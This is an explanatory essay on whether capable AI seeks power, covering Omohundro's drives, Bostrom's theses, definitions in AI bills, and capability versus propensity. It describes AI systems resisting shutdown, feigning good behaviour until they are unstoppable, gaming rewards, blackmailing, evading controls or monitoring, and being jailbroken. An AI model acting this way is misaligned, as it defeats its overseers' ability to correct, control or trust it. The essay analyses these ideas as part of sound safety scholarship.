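# Does Capable AI Seek Power? Definitions, Arguments and the Premises of Catastrophic Risk

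## The argument that capable AI will seek power

According to the power-seeking argument in AI safety, a sufficiently capable AI system would try to gain resources, keep itself running and stop people from interfering, almost regardless of the task its designers gave it, because these things help with nearly any task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the version most people now discuss in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

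Many warnings that AI could bring catastrophe rest on this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found little consensus on how large the danger is. A small group of pessimists expects human extinction by default, other theorists think catastrophe is unlikely but worth studying and preventing, and others doubt that the risk deserves that much attention. Bales and colleagues also point out that the argument does not require a machine to be conscious, to be a person or to have humanlike beliefs and desires.

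### Agents, goals and expected utility

In a very broad sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change. Philosophers usually keep the word for things that perform intentional actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency. Writers on AI risk tend to use a definition between the two. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition applies whatever the goal is and whatever technology the system uses.

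An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Someone who takes a bus to work to earn money for their family has at least two instrumental goals (catching the bus and earning money) and perhaps one final goal (feeding the family). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines people as instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Those ends can be terrible, and the entry includes the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. His intention to press the button fits his desires, even though it is wrong in other ways.

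Most choices involve several outcomes of different value and some uncertainty about which will follow. A utility function deals with the first complication by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility deals with the second. It is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

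Here A is the act, o is each possible outcome, P is probability and U is utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the outcome is the same in either weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

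If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes being dry and free best and being wet least. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A utility function therefore has to record how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

Expected utility theory is the claim that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. It is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories. It concerns how agents ought to choose, and it often fails to predict how people actually do.

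### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's reasoning starts with self-modification. A system that improves its own algorithms performs better at its task from then on, so a single change can bring a very large benefit. A bad change also lasts, which makes it very harmful. If a modification accidentally shifts the system's goals, all its later behaviour will work against what it now values. He inferred that such systems would study their own workings closely before changing anything and would write their goals down explicitly, as a utility function.

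They would also become more rational in the economist's sense, because irrationality wastes resources. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such an agent could travel in circles for ever, using up time and energy only to return to where it started. A system that could inspect its own design would have a reason to remove such faults, and an agent without them would behave as though it maximised expected utility.

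The other drives follow from this. A system would protect its utility function from changes, because a future version with different goals would pursue those instead. It would also protect itself from damage and acquire space, time, matter and energy, which are useful for almost all goals.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later sorted the drives into four groups (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement). He illustrated them with a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would win no more games once unplugged. Its utility function contains no term for human welfare, so harming the person at the plug would not lower its utility. It also has a reason to break into computers for more computing power, which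 would improve its play, and to rob banks for money to buy chess books and tutors.

Suppose each win is worth one unit of utility, the robot would win 100 games in the coming month, and there is a 20% chance that its owner unplugs it on the first day. If the robot does nothing, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it makes the plug impossible to reach and wins five fewer games as a result, its expected utility is 95. Protecting itself scores higher even though its utility function doesn't include survival. If the chance of being unplugged were 2%, doing nothing would score higher, at 98 to 95.

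*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument for self-protection to a conditional: if a player's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but some people at Omohundro's lectures stood up red in the face and shouted. Omohundro did not think the outcome was fixed, and he recommended building systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement like those that restrain people.

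### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He observed that people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. He replaced the drives with two theses.

The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi.

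The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition. The thesis also concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system (one far beyond any human in cognitive ability) whichever goal they chose.

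Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, offers a way to predict some of the behaviour of such a system even if its goals could be nearly anything. He argued that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this is true of many different goals in many different situations. From this claim about what is useful to agents, he drew a conclusion about what they will do, namely that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

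Bostrom discussed five convergent means and attached limits to each.

| Convergent means | Why it helps with many final goals | Limits that Bostrom noted |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | The goal must extend into the future, and software that can copy itself need not protect any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same goals will work towards them | An agent may change its goals to win the trust of others or to save storage |
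| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information improve decisions | Thinking has costs, and good advice can replace it |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more of what the agent values from the same inputs | Developing and learning a technology may cost more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | Expansion may not pay for an agent with poor technology or strong rivals |

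Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire resources. He imagined an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and keeps gathering the resources to do so.

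The best-known illustration of self-preservation comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. Nobody programmed a survival instinct into the robot, and Russell considers the incentive a logical consequence of having any purpose. He proposed to remove this incentive by building machines that aim to satisfy human values but are unsure what those values are. Such a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off, since the person would presumably do so only to prevent a mistake.

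More recent versions of the argument keep the same structure. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare final goals to drivers' destinations, which vary endlessly even though almost every driver has to stop for fuel. They stress the word "almost" because they accept that a machine smarter than any human could in principle care deeply about people.

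### The argument in five steps

Bostrom's 2014 book combined the two theses with a further claim, that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise map of the book, gives its central conclusion as the thesis that existential catastrophe, meaning here the extinction of human civilization, is a plausible default outcome of an explosive growth in machine intelligence. Without the details particular to Bostrom, the classic argument has five steps:

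1. Developers will build highly capable agents.
2. The final goals of these agents may differ from ours.
3. Power helps with most final goals.
4. So these agents will seek power.
5. They will be capable enough to succeed, with catastrophic results.

Power here is shorthand for the things in Bostrom's table, above all continued operation, resources and freedom from interference.

Step 1 is a prediction. Its defenders point to the usefulness of systems that can pursue goals through long, complicated tasks, and to competition between companies and between governments.

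Step 2 is partly conceptual. The orthogonality thesis is meant to show that great intelligence does not by itself guarantee decent goals, which is enough to support the word "may". How often and how much the goals of actual systems will differ from ours is an empirical question, especially about training. Researchers call a system misaligned when the goals it acts on differ from those its developers or users intended. Bales and colleagues cite a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points scored along the way. It learned to steer in circles that kept collecting points.

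Step 3 is mainly a conceptual claim, since its truth depends largely on what one counts as power and how one counts goals, though it also depends on facts about an agent's surroundings. Step 4 belongs to the theory of rational choice. The inference from what would help an agent to what the agent will do rests on the assumption that capable agents choose effective means to their ends.

Step 5 concerns how AI systems might gain power and cause a catastrophe. A system might gain power through its own abilities, for instance by developing weapons or making money on the stock market. Bales and colleagues add that systems that are easy to copy could form a very large cooperating population, and that people might hand over control voluntarily because the systems are useful. Catastrophe would come from conflict, if the systems took resources that people depend on or removed people's ability to intervene.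 Bostrom responds in his book to the objection that testing would reveal a dangerous system in time. He argues that a system with hostile goals would have good reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

Crawford (2023), a critic of the argument, sees it as a reply to two common reassurances: that AI will pursue only the goals people give it, and that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. Crawford also sums up the argument in a parody of Carl Sagan, saying that anyone who wants to make an apple pie must first become dictator of the universe.

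Some of the disagreement concerns the two outer steps, which are familiar kinds of forecast. The more distinctive dispute is whether steps 2 to 4 follow from capability alone. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, or when someone makes it try, whereas power-seeking is a propensity, something a system tends to do. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, separates a weaker claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives, from a stronger one, that it very likely would. If the stronger claim follows from capability alone, we can expect a sufficiently capable system to seek power without examining how its developers trained it or what goals it has. Critics such as the philosophers David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow deny that the inference is so direct, and Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, divides the case into six premises. On their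 approach, predicting power-seeking also requires evidence about a system's goals and the options open to it.

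## When a definition of dangerous AI makes the argument empty

Some arguments that capable AI is dangerous fail because they define the system as dangerous, whatever its training or goals. If we define dangerous AI as AI capable of great harm, then the claim that dangerous AI can do great harm is trivially true. It would be true even in a world without computers, so it gives no reason to worry about any actual system. An argument is circular, or begs the question, when only someone who already accepted its conclusion would accept one of its premises.

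Critics of the power-seeking argument also object to inferring what a system will do from what it can do, and to a theory that no evidence could count against. An argument can have either fault even if all its definitions are sound.

### The substitution test

A reader can detect triviality and many cases of circularity by replacing the suspect term with its definition wherever it appears, then asking which premise could still be false.

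People say that explosives are dangerous, meaning that they can injure people. If an explosive is defined as a substance that can injure people by blowing up, the claim is true by definition. A chemist would instead define an explosive as a material that can react very fast and release a great deal of gas and heat. Under that definition the claim could have been false, and we believe it because of what we know about blast waves and quarry accidents. Neither definition shows that the explosives in a particular shed are likely to hurt anyone, which depends on how much is in there, who has the key and how far away the nearest house is.

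A recent British bill also defines superintelligence in a way that makes it trivially true that superintelligence could endanger the country. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, defines a superintelligence system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same wording from the bill introduced in Parliament in September 2026.

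The triviality doesn't weaken the bill, because a ban on systems that can overpower the police doesn't depend on an argument that they can, though it would weaken a speech that presented the definition as a discovery. Whether anyone is close to building such a system is an open question, which the drafters treated separately. They listed "precursor skills", such as cyberattack, manipulation and acquiring money, which testers can look for in existing systems.

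### Hazard, risk and the slide from "can" to "will"

In standard safety vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition of risk from the international standards bodies, and the EU's AI Act has nearly the same one. Dynamite is always a hazard, but the risk from it can be very small. If we measure risk by expected deaths, a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing a million people carries a risk of 0.001 deaths a year, while one with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 100 people carries a risk of 10 deaths a year.

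Regulators in other industries often set limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the uranium is hazardous at any plant, but the limits apply to the risk of death to a member of the public. A yearly risk above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

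The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "hazard" in a related way in its monitor of AI news. The monitor calls an event an incident if harm has happened and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. It labels its entry *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) a hazard because nobody reported actual harm to people, property or rights, even though the underlying story mentioned models at OpenAI that had circumvented internal controls.

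Evidence about capability identifies hazards. Showing that the risk is high also requires evidence about propensity and safeguards, which people leave out when they go from "can" to "will". The member of Parliament behind the British bill wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent AI "will resist shutdown, self-improve, and self-replicate", whereas the bill's definition contains only "can". The article's prediction covers only systems built with something like today's technical methods, so it depends on an implicit premise about what those methods will produce. That premise needs evidence, which no definition of superintelligence could provide.

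A milder case occurs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. It describes AI systems that become "capable enough to permanently disempower humanity" and adds that "this would plausibly lead to human extinction". The claim is reasonable if "this" refers to disempowerment. But "this" could also refer to the capability, and then two steps are missing, because the systems would have to try to disempower humanity and people would have to fail to stop them.

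### Conclusions hidden in terms

Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive ability, and some lawmakers prefer to keep defining it that way. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko recommended a Google DeepMind scheme that sorts AI into five levels by comparing it with human cognitive abilities. Such a definition leaves open whether people could control a superintelligence.

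Other definitions settle much of that question in advance. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists three characteristics that an AI must have, or easily acquire, to count as artificial superintelligence. It must work autonomously for long stretches, match people in most domains, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with unprecedented risks to humanity. A brilliant machine that people could always correct would not count, so building one could not refute the claim that superintelligence threatens human control. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposed change to a British cyber security bill, likewise includes the ability to "escape human oversight" in its definition of superintelligence.

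A writer can also build a conclusion into the word "misaligned". The boat-racing system that collected points instead of winning was misaligned, but it was not hostile to anyone. If a writer uses "misaligned" to mean "hostile", evidence that training often produces small errors like this starts to look like evidence of hostile machines.

"Loss of control" has the same problem in current policy documents. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system deviates from its operators' rules or pursues unintended goals, which covers the boat example. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Counting incidents by the bill's definition while describing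 the stakes by the safety report's would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, who define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that including steering makes every sufficiently intelligent system, by definition, an agent that shapes the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without being able to drive the car.

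The charge is partly right, because "Superintelligent systems steer the world" is true by definition. But the definition doesn't show that companies will build systems that steer, and on that point the evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer thought that language models only predict text, and that conventional, interpretable software does the planning when companies turn them into agents. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write in *Institutional AI* that the language model itself usually runs the central reasoning loop, selects tools and organises the task. Whether such systems will seek power is still a large open question, because a system can steer very competently towards a goal that someone gave it without trying to gain power over anyone.

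Gallow makes a similar objection to the claim that power is useful. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk relies on two different senses of "intelligence".

### One argument under two definitions

A bill proposed in the US Congress in September 2026 is a good case for the substitution test because it contains two definitions of superintelligence joined by "or". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if its capabilities match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it has the capabilities "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". We can apply the test to the argument that developers will build superintelligence, that superintelligence could disempower humanity, and that it would do so.

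| Premise | With the cognitive definition | With the disempowerment definition |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build superintelligence | They will build systems that match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. This could be false, but is fairly easy to support. | They will build systems able to disempower humanity. This could be false and is much harder to support. |
| Superintelligence could disempower humanity | Systems that match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks could disempower humanity. This could be false. | Systems able to disempower humanity could disempower humanity. This can't be false. |
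| It would try, and people would fail to stop it | This could be false. | This could be false. |

Changing the definition moves the difficulty from one premise to another without reducing it. The argument becomes misleading only if someone uses the cognitive definition to show that superintelligence is coming and the disempowerment definition to show that it is dangerous. That mistake is easy to make now. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders proposed the ban, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Such a model may be close to satisfying the cognitive definition, but that is little evidence about whether it could overthrow a government. In a ban, the "or" between the two definitions is harmless because it only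 makes the ban wider.

The argument can also pass the test. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, from a research group, starts with a definition of superhuman AI as systems at least as capable as any human at almost all tasks and substantially better at some. It then needs three premises:

1. Some of these systems are likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
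3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

All three could be false after substitution, and AI Impacts gives reasons why. A system may need no more goal-directedness than a horse has to be valuable to its owners. The values of an AI trained to match a person's might differ from that person's no more than people's values already differ from one another. And the systems would compete against people who have advanced technology, including other AI, so they might not win even if they were more intelligent. The group considers the argument suggestive but not conclusive. It thinks the argument's success depends on how different the goals are and how large the advantage is, which are quantitative questions that conceptual analysis can't settle.

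An argument can be unproven without being empty. A review in Lawfare calls Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis unproven because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions, which would not be the case if the argument were circular.

### Mill's point

A defender could reply that the complaint about circularity would count against every valid argument, since the conclusion of a valid argument is in some sense already in its premises. John Stuart Mill made this point in *A System of Logic* (1843). If all men are mortal and the Duke of Wellington is a man, then the Duke is mortal, but anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted it of the Duke.

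The Duke was still alive when Mill wrote, but people had excellent grounds for thinking him mortal because a great many other people had died. They could accept those grounds before deciding whether he was mortal. So an argument can have premises that jointly contain its conclusion without being faulty. It is faulty if one of those premises can be supported only by assuming the conclusion. The second premise from AI Impacts is very pessimistic, and together with the others it implies a catastrophe. Still, someone could come to believe or reject it by studying how training affects a system's goals, before forming any view about extinction.

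### Capability as a trigger

Definitions by capability also do honest work that involves no argument at all. A fire code that lists explosive substances tells a warehouse owner which rules apply, and nobody reads it as a forecast. Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold that could play this role for AI:

- **Compute thresholds** refer to the amount of computation used in training. Companies can measure and forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk.
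- **Capability thresholds** refer to what a model can do. Capability is a better proxy than compute and easier to evaluate than risk.
- **Risk thresholds** refer directly to the likelihood and severity of harm. In principle they are the best basis for a decision, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. A risk model links capability to harm by mapping the pathways between them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar procedure for misuse, in which researchers look for plausible ways a capability could lead to harm and then set the threshold. The step from "can" to "will" is therefore explicit, and others can criticise it.

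The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares models with one another rather than measuring their impact, so some model would have high-impact capabilities even if every model were harmless.

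"Systemic risk" is a risk specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition therefore implies that only models with these capabilities can pose systemic risk, but not that all of them do.

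To bridge this gap, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its provider then faces stricter duties. Under Article 52, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, which would make no sense if such models posed systemic risk by definition. A recital adds that the thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and of systemic risk, and whether they are is a factual question.

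California kept the two ideas further apart. In Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

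- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Substituting the definitions turns "frontier models pose catastrophic risks" into a claim about what heavily trained models might do to people and property, which could well be false of a particular model. Evading control counts only if deaths, injuries or damage follow. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* omits this requirement because it lists the harms and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives. On that reading, a model that escaped a test environment and did nothing further would count as a catastrophic risk.

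The size of the training run triggers duties whether or not the model is dangerous. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The legislature acknowledged that smaller models might pose serious dangers in the future and ordered a yearly review of the definition of a frontier model.

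Legislators can also choose a standard between "can" and "will". California's standard is a "foreseeable and material risk". This is easier to meet than the standard in New York's proposed RAISE Act, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

An argument can define its terms well and still be empty if its defenders let nothing count as evidence against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing on behalf of the AI company Mechanize, make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask for a theory of training that makes predictions about earlier systems, and they find only explanations after the fact. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. But they argue that if friendly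 behaviour may always be a mask, the same reasoning would let us suspect any colleague who brings cookies to the office of being a poisoner.

Barnett and colleagues weaken their charge that the theory is untestable by also arguing that the evidence contradicts it. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. They also write that current models misbehave in humanlike ways, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expected alien motives. If the evidence does contradict the theory, then the theory can be tested. The charge then applies mainly to the theory's defenders, who in the critics' view reinterpret their claims whenever the evidence goes against them.

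The investor Marc Andreessen has made the charge more bluntly. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument premise by premise, and several of the premises are definitions, including one that classes claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models as religious speculation. We can apply substitution to critics' arguments too. Once we set the definitions aside, his argument depends largely on the factual premise that arguments for existential risk from AI are untestable, which defenders of those arguments deny.

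A sentence in *Institutional AI* is a clearer example of possible immunity to evidence. Pierucci and colleagues report that a systematic review found no clear cases of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems, and add that this is probably because the systems are not yet sophisticated enough, rather than because the theory is wrong. They may be right, and a lack of evidence can have other explanations too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testers who find no risks have not shown that the risks are low, since flaws often escape notice, particularly when testers have little access or time. But the theory becomes immune to this kind of evidence if someone gives the same explanation at every level of capability.

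Probability theory sets a limit here. Evidence E changes the odds on a theory T by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × P(E given T) / P(E given not-T)

Suppose an experiment would show power-seeking with probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds on the theory by 3, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, which halves them. If a defender of the theory says a negative result would be no evidence either way because the models are too weak, then a negative result must be equally likely whether or not the theory is true. The same must hold for a positive result, so the defender can no longer cite one as support.

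One can still consistently give positive results much more weight than negative ones. If a positive result has a probability of 0.05 on one theory and 0.01 on the other, it multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by 5, while a negative result multiplies them by only about 0.96. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore cite experiments in which models resorted to blackmail and still discount a chatbot's assurances that it is friendly, since training would produce those assurances on either theory. But a hundred independent negative results would reduce the odds to about a sixtieth of what they were.

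The reply that models are "not capable enough yet" becomes testable once its defenders state in advance what level of capability they mean. They might predict, for example, that models able to finish a week-long software project unaided will disable monitoring in at least 5% of tests where the monitoring blocks their task. If models reach that level and don't disable the monitoring, the defenders' case is weaker.

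## What it means for an AI system to be capable

Claims about an AI system's capabilities usually start from tests, which record only what the system did under certain conditions. Inferring what the system *can* do from those results requires an account of what a capability is. Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional, so that "she can swim" means "she would swim if she tried". Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed at X when it tried.

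### The conditional analysis

Suppose we want to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he correctly identifies one forgery, he may have guessed, so we need to see him succeed with many vases. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability, because the lighting is not a fact about Kevin. Cognitive scientists call the ability "competence" and its successful display "performance". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also uses this distinction.

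Kevin could also be right about every vase without being able to detect forgeries. He might have memorised these vases and their labels, or he might be separating battered vases from well-kept ones in a batch where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Language models sometimes succeed in this way too. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues' work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

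The word "tried" in the analysis excludes these accidental successes, but it needs a definition that fits a language model. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at X if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X. This definition doesn't assume that a model has a will. They propose to check whether an output is directed at X by changing the input.

Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and should stay the same when we replace the plus sign with the word "plus". Now suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question. It will again give the correct sum, but it will still answer 57 after we change 23 to 24, because it is following the instruction and not trying to add.

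A model can also attempt a task and fail. A model that added without carrying would answer that 27 and 35 make 52, but its answers would still depend on the right features of the question. Harding and Sharadin accept that their check can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in every situation, so researchers may sometimes have to examine the computations inside the model.

On this account, testers measure a capability by discarding the outputs that were not attempts and calculating how often the rest succeeded. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests to find a flaw in a piece of software. It refuses 950, attempts 50 and finds the flaw in 45. Its raw score is 4.5%, but it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. The second figure is a better guide to the capability, though the model may have attempted only the easy cases. Harding and Sharadin advise caution whenever a model attempts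 only a narrow range of questions.

### Why a failed test does not prove incapacity

On the conditional analysis, a model lacks a capability only if there are no conditions under which it would reliably succeed, and testers can try only some conditions. Researchers have often improved a model's results without changing the model, by putting worked examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or changing how they sample outputs or how the software splits text into pieces. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, whereas step-by-step reasoning makes success more likely once it is trying.

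A failure is still evidence that the model lacks the ability, and the evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried to bring the ability out. If a small amount of extra training is enough to make the model succeed, it probably had the ability already.

Whether an AI system is capable of something also depends on what we count as the system. Suppose a company puts a filter between its model and the public that blocks all instructions for making a bomb. The model can still write the instructions even though the product can't provide them, and anyone who stole the model without the filter would have that capability.

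*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses a definition that is easier to apply, in which capability is what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. The paper avoids the word "intelligence" on the ground that it may bring in assumptions from biology and lead to tautological conclusions. The definition makes results easy to compare, but a model that refuses to take part counts as incapable under that protocol. The conditional analysis is a better guide to danger, because someone else may find a protocol under which the model doesn't refuse.

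### A capability without the propensity

A chatbot may be capable of something it almost never does. For example, a language model trained on a large part of the internet can write hate speech. Its developer then trains it further using people's ratings of its answers, and hateful answers get low ratings. After this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model refuses nearly all requests for hate speech.

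Harding and Sharadin argue that it usually keeps the ability. Cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, can still get hate speech out of it, and a little more training can easily undo the refusals. The feedback has changed how often the model tries, while leaving its chance of success when it tries about the same. If we leave accidental successes aside, the relation is:

P(does X) = P(tries X) × P(succeeds at X given that it tries)

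Propensity is how often a model tries to do something, and capability is how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a model tries to comply with 80% of requests for hate speech and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. It then produces hate speech in response to 72% of requests. If further training reduces the attempts to 0.1% of requests, that figure falls to 0.09%, although the model is as capable as before.

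*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and researchers have begun to measure propensities separately from capabilities. In experiments reported in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities performed differently because of propensities such as risk aversion.

The conditional analysis faces a problem if safety training works so perfectly that no prompt can make the model try. The model might still be such that it would succeed if it tried, but most of us would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin admit this problem, which philosophers know from human cases. One possible fix is to require that some action actually available to the model would lead to success. Current safety training is far from perfect, so the problem is mostly theoretical for existing models.

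### Müller and Cannon's objection

Capability also matters to a well-known objection to the argument for catastrophic risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce that argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises under suitable interpretations, but think the word "intelligence" must change meaning between them. If so, the argument equivocates and its conclusion doesn't follow.

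They argue that the first premise requires intelligence to be general. Bostrom's book defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and this breadth would make such a system hard to control. In the second premise, intelligence is merely instrumental, the skill at means-ends reasoning that Bostrom had in mind, and it is easy to believe that such skill can serve any goal.

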